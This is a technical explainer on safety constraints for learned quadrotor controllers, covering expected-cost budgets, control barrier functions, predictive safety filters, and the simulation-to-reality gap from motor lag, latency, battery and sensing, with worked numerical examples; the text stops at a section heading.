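# The simulation-to-reality gap in safety-constrained drone learning, and what toy environments can validate

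## What does it mean for a learned drone controller to be safe?

A quadrotor is a drone that uses four rotors to stay up and steer. Its controller is the software that turns measurements such as position, speed and tilt into motor commands. Engineers have long derived controllers from the equations of motion, but over the past decade many researchers have trained them instead. A neural network flies a simulated drone through many thousands of short flights, and an algorithm adjusts the network to favour behaviour that scored well. The trained network is a *policy*, a function that maps what the drone observes to its next command. To prevent crashes, researchers add a *safety constraint*, a condition such as "stay at least a metre from every obstacle". They then load the trained policy onto real hardware.

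Simulators never behave exactly like hardware, so a constraint that held in every simulated flight may fail in a real one. The value of the simulated result depends partly on how "safe" was defined during training. The word has two technical meanings in this field, and a policy can satisfy one of them while still hitting obstacles.

### How a quadrotor moves

The rotors of a standard quadrotor all push in the same direction, up through the top of the airframe. None of them pushes sideways, so the drone has to tilt before it can go anywhere but up or down. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated benchmarks for comparing controllers, give the equations for a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane. Write T₁ and T₂ for the thrusts of the two rotor pairs, m for the mass, θ for the tilt, g for gravity, ℓ for the lever arm and I for the moment of inertia. Then:

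sideways acceleration = sin θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m

vertical acceleration = cos θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m − g

angular acceleration of the tilt = (T₂ − T₁) · ℓ / I

When the drone is level, its thrust produces no sideways acceleration at any throttle. To hold its height at tilt θ, the drone needs a total thrust of mg / cos θ, which gives it a sideways acceleration of g · tan θ, or about 3.6 m/s² at 20 degrees. To brake, it must rotate back through level and lean the other way. A difference in thrust between the rotor pairs directly sets only the angular acceleration of the tilt. That acceleration has to build up into a rotation rate, then a tilt, then a sideways speed, and then a change of position, so a dodge starts well before the drone has visibly moved.

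Conventional flight software handles this chain with nested control loops. The outermost loop compares the drone's position with its target and computes the acceleration needed. The next loop converts that acceleration into a total thrust and a tilt, a third converts the tilt into a rotation rate, and the innermost converts the rotation rate into motor speeds. Each loop runs faster than the one around it, so the outer loop can be designed as if the inner one responded almost instantly. A policy can take over at any level.

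| The policy commands | The conventional loops still handle |
|---|---|
| A target position or velocity | Acceleration, tilt, rotation rate, motors |
| An acceleration | Tilt, rotation rate, motors |
| Total thrust and tilt | Rotation rate, motors |
| Total thrust and rotation rates | Motors, by way of the rate loop |
| Four motor thrusts | Only the speed control of each motor |

A policy that commands velocities needs to learn little about the aircraft, but it can react only as quickly as the inner control loops allow. A policy that commands motor thrusts can fly more aggressively, but it depends more on how well the simulator models the motors. The choice of command type also determines what counts as a safe command. A rule that limits acceleration protects the drone only if the inner loops deliver the acceleration it permits.

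### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy through repeated attempts. At each time step, the policy receives the system's state, which for a drone is its position, velocity, tilt and rotation rates, and issues a command. The system then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a numerical reward, perhaps for progress towards a waypoint. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a flight, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and command, apart from chance. The most widely used algorithms don't need equations for the system. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes such algorithms as extremely data hungry and lacking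 any safety guarantee of their own.

Training in simulation avoids the crashes that a real drone would suffer early on, when the controller's commands are close to random. It also makes it practical to collect the large amount of experience that learning takes. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) trained three variants of a standard algorithm to balance a pole on a cart, a far simpler machine than a quadrotor, and each variant used more than nine hours of simulated time. A drone that flies for ten minutes per battery charge would need more than fifty charges to fly that long. A single copy of the safe-control-gym simulator on a 2021 laptop produced data 10 to 20 times faster than real time, and newer simulators run many copies at once. A simulator can also restart a flight from any state and give the experimenter the drone's exact position, which no real sensor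 does.

### A budget for expected cost

The commonest way to put a safety constraint into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward r, the designer defines a cost c that is positive whenever something unsafe happens, and sets a budget d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d

Here xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ is the command, and E is the average over everything random: the starting state, gusts, sensor noise and the policy's own exploration. Some authors leave the discount out of the cost. A common solution method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the policy is over budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of the CMDP to the cost sum having the same form as the reward sum, which lets existing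 algorithms carry over almost unchanged.

A budget is the right way to limit some quantities. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds. When the car uses that energy does not matter. Collisions are different, because a drone cannot make up for one by flying carefully afterward.

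A learned drone controller can meet its safety constraint and still hit obstacles. Suppose a drone crosses a warehouse past a pillar. Each control step inside the pillar's outline incurs a cost of 1, without discounting, and the budget is an average of 0.1 per flight. The fastest route passes right beside the pillar, and sensor noise pushes the drone into it on 2 flights in 100, for 4 steps each time. The average cost is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, which is within the budget. Further training will not move the route farther from the pillar, because a wider route takes longer and earns less reward.

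Discounting can make a safety constraint much weaker. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300, six seconds into a flight at 50 commands per second, counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If the flight ends on impact, a policy that hits the pillar at step 300 on *every* flight satisfies a budget of 0.05.

The budget still limits the chance of a violation. Wachi and colleagues use an inequality showing that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. An undiscounted budget of 0.001 would hold the collision rate to at most one flight in a thousand. At a budget of exactly zero, a policy that truly satisfies the constraint enters the unsafe region with probability zero. Few designers set the budget that low, and training can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of flights. Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three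 levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method merely encourages. They place the expected-cost budget in the last group, which is the weakest. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, add that methods of this kind may have to violate a constraint to learn to respect it, which rules them out for training directly on a physical drone.

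### A limit that holds at every instant

In the stricter sense of "safe", the constraint must hold at every moment of every flight, not just on average. Checking at each moment whether the constraint holds is not enough, because a collision can become unavoidable before the constraint is violated. A drone that flies at 5 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s² (a tilt of about 27 degrees) needs 2.5 metres to stop. If it is still flying at 5 m/s one metre from the wall, it has not yet violated the constraint, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

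Control theorists work with a *safe set*, a set of states that the system must never leave, chosen so that staying inside is always possible. For a drone near a wall, the set has to involve speed as well as position. A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it remains in it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a controller as safe with respect to a set if it makes the set forward invariant.

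To turn the definition into something a flight computer can enforce, we can describe the safe set with a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a drone that must keep a distance R from a post, h could be the current distance minus R. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition for invariance, which is that the rate of change dh/dt must not be negative wherever h = 0. (The gradient of h must also not vanish there.) This condition applies only on the boundary, so it allows a controller to fly fast toward the post and reverse at the last instant. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would rule this out, but it would also stop the drone from ever moving closer to the post, even from fifty metres away, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) rejects that requirement as too restrictive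 inside the set.

The modern condition lies between the two. It lets h fall, but more slowly the smaller h becomes:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. With α = 2 per second, a drone that has 3 metres of margin may approach at up to 6 m/s, and one that has half a metre left may approach at 1 m/s. To see that the condition keeps the drone inside, multiply it by the positive number e^(αt). The left side is then the derivative of e^(αt) · h(t), so this product never decreases, and therefore

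h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt)

A flight that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 can drift towards the boundary but cannot cross it. A function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if in every relevant state at least one available command satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh. They also point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the set, where h is negative, the condition forces h to rise, so the controller steers back towards the set.

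Finding a valid h is the hard part, and quadrotors make it harder. If h depends only on position, dh/dt depends on velocity, so a controller that sets acceleration or thrust cannot directly change dh/dt. One remedy is to include the braking distance in h. For a drone at distance s from a wall, with approach speed v and braking limit a, the function h = s − v²/(2a) has a rate of change that depends on the braking command, and full braking keeps that rate at zero or above. If the real drone brakes less sharply than the designer assumed, it cannot stop in time from some of the states that h marks as safe.

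### Safety filters

A CBF leads directly to a *safety filter*, a component that sits between the policy and the drone and alters commands only when it must. If û is the command that the policy proposes, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − û‖²  subject to  dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

and sends the answer u to the drone. For a large class of systems, quadrotors among them, the rate of change of the state is a linear function of the command plus a term that does not involve it. The constraint is then linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve at every control step. With one constraint and no limit on the size of u, the solution has a closed form. When û already satisfies the constraint, u equals û and the filter does nothing. The policy can be any network trained by any method, because the argument for invariance never refers to it.

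According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, one weakness of CBFs is that they do not guarantee commands within the limits of real motors. If the only command that satisfies the condition requires twice the available thrust, the program has no usable solution.

The *predictive safety filter* builds such limits in and does not need a formula for the whole safe set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced the version that later work builds on. At each step, the filter uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of commands, with the first as close as possible to the policy's command û. Every planned state and command must respect its limits, and the plan must end in a small terminal set where a known simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a drone, the terminal set might consist of near-stationary hovering in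 free space. If a plan that meets these conditions can begin with û, the filter leaves û unchanged. The filter applies only the first command of the plan and then plans again.

When the solver finds no new plan, the filter follows the rest of the last plan that worked, which leads into the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. With a perfect model, the drone cannot violate its limits once the first plan exists. For an imperfect model, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tighten the limits by the width of the tube.

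A predictive filter requires more computation in flight than a CBF filter. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a CBF filter handles a single one-step constraint, while a predictive filter solves an optimal control problem over the whole planning horizon, and that problem is not convex when the dynamics are nonlinear. They also describe a third approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest possible safe set in advance on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The planar quadrotor above has six, so 50 grid points per variable make about 16 billion cells, and a quadrotor in three dimensions has twelve.

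Either kind of filter protects the drone but does not make it fly well. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe *chattering*, in which the drone oscillates because the policy keeps pushing it towards the boundary and the filter keeps pushing it back.

### The safety contract

A filter's guarantees depend on an accurate position estimate, enough thrust and a model that is close to reality. A *safety contract* states explicitly what the safety components guarantee, under which assumptions, and through which software interface. Ma, Yang and Lu (2026) use "contract" to mean the interface in *ParallelCBF*, a software framework for training drones behind CBF filters. Their filter takes in the observation, the policy's proposed command and a record of relative positions and velocities. It returns the corrected command, a diagnostic flag and the value of each barrier function. An interface defined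 this precisely lets a team replace the policy without changing the filter, but a safety claim also requires the guarantee and its assumptions.

A full contract for the drone and the post might guarantee that a flight which starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 until landing. It would assume that the post does not move, the position estimate is within 5 centimetres of the truth, the filter runs every 20 milliseconds, and the drone can always brake at 5 m/s². Its interface would specify that commands are accelerations in metres per second squared, in a frame fixed to the ground, and that the filter raises a flag and commands a stop when it finds no solution.

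Each part can fail independently. If a policy outputs numbers between −1 and 1 and the filter reads them as metres per second squared, the interface is wrong even if every equation is right. A drone with a half-empty battery may violate the braking assumption even when the software runs correctly. Interface bugs can be found without flying the drone, but assumptions are harder to check. Brunke and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the premises behind safety guarantees, such as a known bound on disturbances, are difficult to verify before the robot operates.

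### Toy environments and the gap

A *toy environment* is a simulated task simple enough that a person can work out the correct behaviour by hand. In ParallelCBF's, a point moves in a plane and has to avoid a single circle. The simplest quadrotor in safe-control-gym only goes up and down, with acceleration T/m − g. A point avoiding a circle is a poor model of a drone, but the developer can calculate the correct command on paper and compare it with the one the filter returns. Ma and colleagues adopt the principle that a framework's contracts should pass on toy tasks before anyone uses them in training runs of many millions of steps.

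Policies train in full physics simulators, which are an intermediate step between toy environments and real aircraft. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on hardware. It affects both senses of "safe". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected cost under the system's true dynamics, which the learner does not have. A policy trained in simulation has met its budget only under the simulator's dynamics, so its expected cost on the real drone may be higher. A safety filter is also affected because it calculates dh/dt, or its backup plan, from a model that may not match the real drone.

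At each time step, the gap appears as *model mismatch*, the error between the next state a model predicts and the one that occurs. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the true next state as the model's prediction plus an error term w, and assume that w always lies in a known, bounded set. A filter designed for that set is guaranteed to keep the drone within its limits only while w stays in the set.

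## How does a simulated quadrotor differ from a real one?

The error term w has many causes, and a safety filter's bound has to cover their combined effect. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts these causes into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Many of the published measurements come from the Crazyflie, a hand-sized, open-source research quadrotor that weighs about 30 to 45 grams.

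### Motor lag and delays

A rotor takes time to change speed. Simulators that include this effect usually model it as a first-order lag with a time constant T. After a sudden change in the commanded speed, the rotor completes 63% of the change by time T and 95% by 3T. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer et al., 2026) measured rotor speeds in flight with an infrared sensor and found T = 50 ms for the newer, brushless Crazyflie. A drone flying at 3 m/s travels 15 cm in that time. The older, brushed Crazyflie responds more slowly, with a T of about 65 to 73 ms according to *Data-Driven System Identification of Quadrotors Subject to Motor Delays* (2024).

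A single time constant leaves out some of the motor's behaviour. Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Crazyflow*, a simulator built around the Crazyflie, note that motor controllers typically apply torque only to speed a rotor up, so it slows down at a different rate. A rotor that is speeding up also twists the airframe in the opposite direction. Two earlier simulators, Flightmare and L2F, omit this reaction torque, and in both the simulated Crazyflie crashed on a fast circle that the real one completed. Flightmare was designed for racing drones, whose motors respond so quickly that the omission does little harm.

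Measurements and commands also arrive late. In many laboratories, cameras on the walls track the drone, an estimator processes the data, and a radio link carries either the position or the command. Gräfe and colleagues model the delay from the filters and the link as a fixed 8 ms. In *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors*, Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues (2022) fitted a total latency of about 18 ms to an hour of Crazyflie flight data. At 3 m/s, a drone travels another 5 cm in that time. A controller that computes its commands too slowly adds further delay.

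A simulator can have its own timing faults. CrazySim runs the Crazyflie's actual firmware next to a physics engine, and their clocks disagree whenever the physics runs slower than real time. Schuck and colleagues corrected four faults in CrazySim, then put them back one at a time. Restoring only the clock fault doubled the distance between the simulated and real paths on a fast circle, from 125 to 251 mm.

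### Battery and firmware

The voltage of a lithium-polymer cell falls from 4.2 V when full to about 3.2 V at the lowest healthy level. According to *L1Quad* (2023), the thrust from a given motor command is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 3.2 V the command produces only 58% of its original thrust. A drone that can lift 1.75 times its weight on a full battery, which is typical of the brushed Crazyflie, can barely hover near the end of the charge and has no thrust left for braking. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the Crazyflie became uncontrollable at low voltage, even under its built-in controllers.

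Voltage also dips briefly whenever the motors draw more power, so a drone loses some thrust just when it starts a hard manoeuvre. Flight firmware often compensates by raising the motor command as the voltage drops, which works until the command reaches its maximum. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) describe the effect of this limit on the brushless Crazyflie in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*. A sharp turn can require more from one motor than it can produce, even if the total thrust is feasible. The firmware then subtracts the excess from all four motors, which roughly preserves the turn but reduces the total thrust below what the policy commanded.

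One study modelled the battery, the compensation and the saturation in its training simulator, then tested whether a policy flies better if it can also read the voltage. On hardware, the policy that could read it had a 15.3% lower tracking error than a policy with the same thrust limit and no voltage reading.

Other software differences are mistakes. In CrazySim's default configuration, Schuck and colleagues found a typo that made one aerodynamic term ten times larger for one propeller than for the other three. They also found thrust settings for a different Crazyflie model.

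### Air

Drag opposes the drone's motion, and at low speeds simulators usually make it proportional to velocity. Gräfe and colleagues leave it out and still report good performance up to about 3 m/s. Drag matters more for accurate prediction. *Learning to Fly* (2021) introduced gym-pybullet-drones, a widely used simulator with optional models of drag, ground effect and downwash. Schuck and colleagues compared fast circles flown in this simulator with real ones. The paths differed by 122 mm without drag, 83 mm with the built-in drag model, and 41 mm with drag coefficients fitted to the real aircraft.

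Ground effect is the extra thrust that a rotor produces close to a surface. *AM-Bench* (2026), a simulation suite for drones with arms, uses the formula

thrust without ground effect / thrust with it = 1 − ρ · (r / 4z)²

where r is the rotor's radius, z its height above the surface and ρ a constant for the strength of the effect. With ρ = 1, a rotor gains 33% at a height of half its radius, 6.7% at one radius and 1.6% at two, so the effect matters mainly for take-off, landing and flight just above furniture. A drone that hovers half over the edge of a desk gains thrust on one side only, which tilts it.

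A drone that passes under a quadrotor loses lift because of downwash, the air that the upper quadrotor pushes down. The loss depends on the upper quadrotor's motion as well as its distance. *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with one quadrotor fixed to a force sensor and another moving up and down above it. The force on the lower quadrotor differed depending on whether the upper one was approaching or retreating, and the difference grew with the upper one's speed.

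### Mass and balance

A drone's moment of inertia (its resistance to rotation) is harder to measure than its weight and changes with every attachment. According to Gräfe and colleagues, propeller guards raise the weight of the brushless Crazyflie by 10%, from 40 to 44 grams. Because the guards sit far from the centre, they nearly double the drone's moment of inertia about the vertical axis.

A simulator's predictions are particularly sensitive to small errors in the drone's centre of gravity. If the true centre is 2 mm to one side of the simulated one, hover thrust on a 44-gram drone produces an unmodelled torque of about 0.0009 newton-metres. At the inertia that Gräfe and colleagues report, this would tilt an uncorrected drone by about 30 degrees in 200 ms. Feedback control corrects most of the error in real flight, but predictions made without feedback soon become inaccurate. When Gräfe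 and colleagues replayed recorded motor commands through their simulator, it reproduced the drone's behaviour for about 200 ms and then increasingly diverged.

### Sensing

On hardware, a policy receives only an estimate of the drone's state. Velocity is the weakest part of that estimate because no sensor on a typical small drone measures it directly. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) flew one policy on ten quadrotors. Some, which took their velocity straight from the motion-capture system, slowly bobbed up and down. The team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 ms. If a drone brakes at 5 m/s², a 20 ms delay makes the speed the policy receives 0.1 m/s too high.

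Most of these experiments use motion capture, which is far more accurate than the positioning available in a warehouse or outdoors. *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (2026) extends the Crazyflow simulator to simulate the degraded position feedback from ultra-wideband radio, a common indoor substitute for motion capture.

### Which differences matter most

*System identification* means measuring a real system to set the parameters of its model. *Domain randomisation* trains the policy across many simulators with randomly varied parameters, so that it depends less on any one value. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately and together. "Zero-shot" means that the policy flies on hardware without further training. The policies commanded total thrust and rotation rates, and flew a Crazyflie around a figure-eight every 5.5 seconds,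 at up to 1.6 m/s.

The mean horizontal error was 28 mm when mass, inertia, motor time constant and thrust coefficient (the factor that converts rotor speed into thrust) were all calibrated. The team then changed one parameter at a time, which gave the errors below, in millimetres.

| Parameter | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomised ±30% | Calibrated, randomised ±30% | Calibrated, randomised ±10% |
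|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 66 | 41 |
| Inertia | 41 | 46 | 53 | 36 |
| Motor time constant | 36 | 44 | 57 | 40 |
| Thrust coefficient | 107 | 35 | 50 | 34 |

Mass and thrust coefficient matter most, probably because they determine how much the drone accelerates for a given command. A policy trained on a simulated drone 30% too heavy learns to hover with 30% too much thrust. Randomisation corrected the error in the thrust coefficient but not in mass, even though a ±30% range around the wrong mass still includes the true one. When the calibration was good, randomisation made tracking worse in every case. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring parameters where possible and randomising only the sensitive ones that remain uncertain.

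This selective approach is one of five factors in the SimpleFlight training method. Two of the factors concern the networks' inputs. The policy receives the drone's velocity and its orientation as a rotation matrix. A second network, which estimates future reward during training, also receives the elapsed time. Replacing the rotation matrix with a quaternion, a more compact encoding of orientation, lowered training performance by about 64%.

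A third factor is a reward for smooth commands. Penalising the change between successive commands gave errors of 16, 28 and 51 mm on slow, normal and fast figure-eights. Penalising the drone's acceleration instead gave errors of 183 and 329 mm at the slow and normal speeds, and the fast flight failed. When a low-pass filter smoothed the commands after the policy had chosen them, the drone failed at all three speeds. The last factor is training on larger batches of simulated flight, which kept improving real flights after results in simulation had levelled off.

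The low sensitivity to motor lag depends on what the policy commands. In 2022, Gronauer and colleagues trained 81 networks under nine combinations of simulated motor lag and latency, and flew each one three times on a Crazyflie. Policies that commanded the motors directly did well only when the simulated lag and latency were close to the fitted values (about 100 ms and 18 ms) or a little above them, and did worst with no latency. Policies that commanded rotation rates tolerated much larger errors because a conventional controller on the drone corrected the motors. Policies that commanded tilt flew worst, although they should have been the most tolerant. The team attributes this to the policies' low update rate of 25 commands per second.

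Motor lag appeared to matter less in an earlier study, *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which also commanded the motors directly. Leaving lag out of the simulator raised the mean error on a Crazyflie figure-eight only from 0.19 to 0.21 m, while leaving out sensor and motor noise raised it to 0.24 m. Molchanov and colleagues' errors were large to begin with, which may have hidden the effect of lag, and they used motion capture, whereas Gronauer and colleagues relied on the drone's own sensors. They had also removed a firmware filter that delayed the gyroscope signal, and this noticeably reduced oscillations.

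The 2019 results on randomisation agree with the newer ones. Molchanov and colleagues flew the same policies on three quadrotors of 33, 73 and 124 grams. Varying the parameters by 20% left the error on the Crazyflie almost unchanged, at 0.20 m, but reduced it from 0.47 to 0.33 m on the largest drone, whose parameters they had not identified.

Eschmann and colleagues conclude that firmware delays and other implementation details now matter more than errors in physical parameters, which engineers can identify fairly easily. This is partly because their policy has a memory and infers properties such as the thrust-to-weight ratio from how the drone responds in the first moments of flight. The policy can compensate for an unexpected mass, but a late velocity signal corrupts the data it uses to infer that mass. The SimpleFlight results show that a wrong mass can still be enough to make a policy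 without memory fail.

### How well plain flight now transfers

Transfer from simulation to hardware now works well on many airframes when there are no obstacles or safety constraints. Schuck and colleagues offer two kinds of model in Crazyflow. One represents each rotor and copies the onboard controllers. The other treats the drone and its inner control loops as a single system and needs less than four minutes of flight data to fit. To test the second, they flew the same conventional controller in simulation and on five real drones. The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) distance between the simulated and real positions, in millimetres.

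| Drone | Circle in 9 s | Circle in 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie 2.1 | 13.5 | 19.1 |
| Crazyflie with thrust upgrade | 16.9 | 27.4 |
| Crazyflie Brushless | 17.9 | 63.0 |
| Custom drone, 660 g | 50.1 | 87.9 |
| Holybro X500, 2.2 kg | 58.7 | 160.3 |

The gap grows with speed on every drone. For the X500, 160 mm is about a third of the half-metre distance between its motors.

Policies trained in Crazyflow without randomisation follow a path more closely than most earlier ones. After 1.56 seconds of training, one tracked a 10-second figure-eight on a brushless Crazyflie with an error of 8.7 mm. In another experiment, the team threw a drone into the air, trained a recovery policy from scratch in 0.37 seconds, and sent it to the drone by radio before it hit the ground. This worked in 17 of 20 throws. A tracking policy also stayed stable with a low battery, with a propeller guard removed,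 and with an 11-gram payload (about a quarter of the drone's mass), although the payload increased its error.

Direct motor control is still less accurate. A policy that commanded rotor speeds followed a 5.5-second figure-eight with an error of 145 mm, compared with 11.8 mm for one that commanded tilt and thrust. The comparison is imperfect because the first policy flew the older brushed Crazyflie and had been trained only to reach a fixed point.

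The RAPTOR policy gives up some accuracy to be able to fly many different quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues trained one policy for each of 1,000 randomly generated quadrotors, then trained one small network to imitate them all. Without retraining, it flew real quadrotors that weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and used four kinds of flight controller. Across these and two simulated drones, the average RMS error was 0.11 m on a 10-second figure-eight and 0.20 m on a 5.5-second one. It also flew outdoors in gusts of up to 10 m/s.

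*E2E-Fly* (2026) uses a simpler method for zero-shot transfer. It gives the simulated and real drones the same sudden command and adjusts the simulator until their responses match.

### Average error and worst deviation

These results are averages, but a safety constraint depends on the worst moment. Suppose a drone follows a 10-second path perfectly except for a tenth of a second, when it is 150 mm off. Its RMS error is 15 mm. A drone that is always 15 mm off has the same RMS error, but only the first drone could hit an obstacle 100 mm from the path.

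The usual measurements also leave out some of the moments that matter most for safety. Schuck and colleagues compute the gap over the middle one of three laps to reduce the influence of starting and stopping, even though a drone may have to stop to avoid a wall. Chen and colleagues average only the horizontal error, which excludes any loss of height. Aljalbout and colleagues formally define the performance gap as the difference between a policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality, so their definition also relies on averages. None of these measures limits the largest deviation, and putting a statistical bound on it requires measuring it over many flights.

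*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports tests of one policy in a second, more detailed simulator and on a real quadrotor. Across 100 flights in the second simulator, the policy's velocity-tracking cost differed by 13.2% from its cost in the training simulator, but in the worst case the drone entered an obstacle by 97.1 mm. The real quadrotor reached all 12 of its goals. It flew 11 of the legs without a collision and entered an obstacle by 8 cm on the other.

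## Why can a safety guarantee that holds in simulation fail in flight?

A safety guarantee is a theorem that a drone will stay in its safe set if certain conditions hold, and it no longer applies if any of them fails. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, proves a typical guarantee for a safety filter on a quadrotor that flies at a fixed height among circular obstacles. The filter keeps the drone clear of every obstacle if the drone starts in a suitable state, accelerates as commanded, knows its exact position and velocity, and always has at least one command that satisfies the filter.

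In simulation, most of these conditions hold because the programmer built them in. Rahmadiansah's simulated drone is a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, and the filter reads its position directly from the simulator. In a test with three obstacles, the drone stayed outside the 45 cm safety margin around each one, by only 1 mm at the closest point. Such a small clearance is normal because a filter that changes commands as little as possible lets the drone fly right up to the limit. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, add that controllers that optimise performance tend to bring the drone close to the boundary, where a disturbance can push it across.

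*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to preserve safety guarantees despite disturbances, limited commands, intermittent checks and imperfect state estimates. Most of these methods reduce the space in which the drone can fly.

### A stopping example

For example, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a Crazyflie under three limits. The drone had to stay within 0.95 m of the centre along each horizontal axis, fly no faster than 2 m/s along either, and tilt no more than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

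At constant height, a tilt of 0.25 radians gives a braking acceleration of g · tan 0.25, or about 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80 m. A drone that passes the centre at full speed and brakes immediately stops 15 cm short of the wall.

If braking begins 0.1 seconds late, the drone travels another 0.20 m, so it needs 1.00 m to stop and crosses the wall by 5 cm. The 0.1 seconds is an assumption, but the motor lag and latency measured on brushed Crazyflies add up to nearly as much. The filter in this test ran 25 times a second, and at 2 m/s the drone moves 8 cm between checks, so in the worst case it needs 1.08 m. To be sure of stopping, it would have to pass the centre at no more than about 1.85 m/s.

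A filter that intervenes as late as possible would not brake at the centre at all. It would let the drone continue until the wall was exactly 0.80 m away. From there, any one of these errors carries the drone past the wall:

| Error | Distance past the wall |
|---|---|
| Braking starts 0.1 s late | 20 cm |
| Braking is 10% weaker than the model predicts | 9 cm |
| The drone passes the braking point just after a check | up to 8 cm |
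| The speed reading is 0.1 m/s too low | 8 cm |
| The position reading is 5 cm too far from the wall | 5 cm |

### An inaccurate model

Suppose a CBF filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh in its model, but wind or a modelling error makes the true rate lower by up to d. In flight, the filter then ensures only that

dh/dt ≥ −αh − d

To see where this leads, define z = h + d/α. Because d/α is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, so dz/dt ≥ −αh − d = −αz. This is the original barrier condition with z in place of h, and therefore z(t) ≥ z(0) · e^(−αt). Written in terms of h:

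h(t) ≥ (h(0) + d/α) · e^(−αt) − d/α

The exponential term decays to zero, leaving −d/α. With h as the distance to the limit in metres, d = 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the drone ends up 0.1 m beyond the limit if the error stays at its maximum and the policy keeps pushing outward. There, the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s, which the disturbance cancels exactly.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) established this kind of result in general form. A set is *input-to-state safe* if, under a bounded disturbance, some slightly larger set is forward invariant. How much larger depends on the size of the disturbance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) had already analysed how barrier functions respond to errors in the system's equations. Kolathaya and Ames point to earlier experiments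 in which flying robots collided because of delays in sensing and actuation. Engineers usually added a buffer to prevent this, but they had no theory for how large to make it.

To keep the original safe set, the filter can enforce a tighter condition in the model:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + d

The disturbance lowers the true rate by at most d, so the true rate still satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. However, the margin reduces the drone's usable space. When h is less than d/α, the stricter condition requires h to increase, so the drone has to back away. In still air, this effectively moves the limit inward by 0.1 m. A larger α reduces this loss, but it also lets the drone approach faster and brake later.

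This derivation requires a fixed bound on how much the disturbance changes dh/dt, but even a small disturbance can have a large effect. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a system with dx/dt = −x + x²u, which is safe while x ≤ 2. With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero and stays safe. If a disturbance adds 1 to the command, then at x = 2 the state grows at −2 + 4 = 2 per second and continues without limit. They add a term to the command that pushes x away from the boundary, most strongly where commands have the most influence on h. In this example, the term keeps x below 2.25. Qi and colleagues use the same kind of term in a filter for learned drone policies.

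A worst-case margin is wasteful when the disturbance is usually small. In *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024) instead estimate the disturbance while the robot moves and learn a correction to the model. With a good estimate, the margin has to cover only what the estimate misses. They validated the method on a small physical racing car.

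### Gaps between checks

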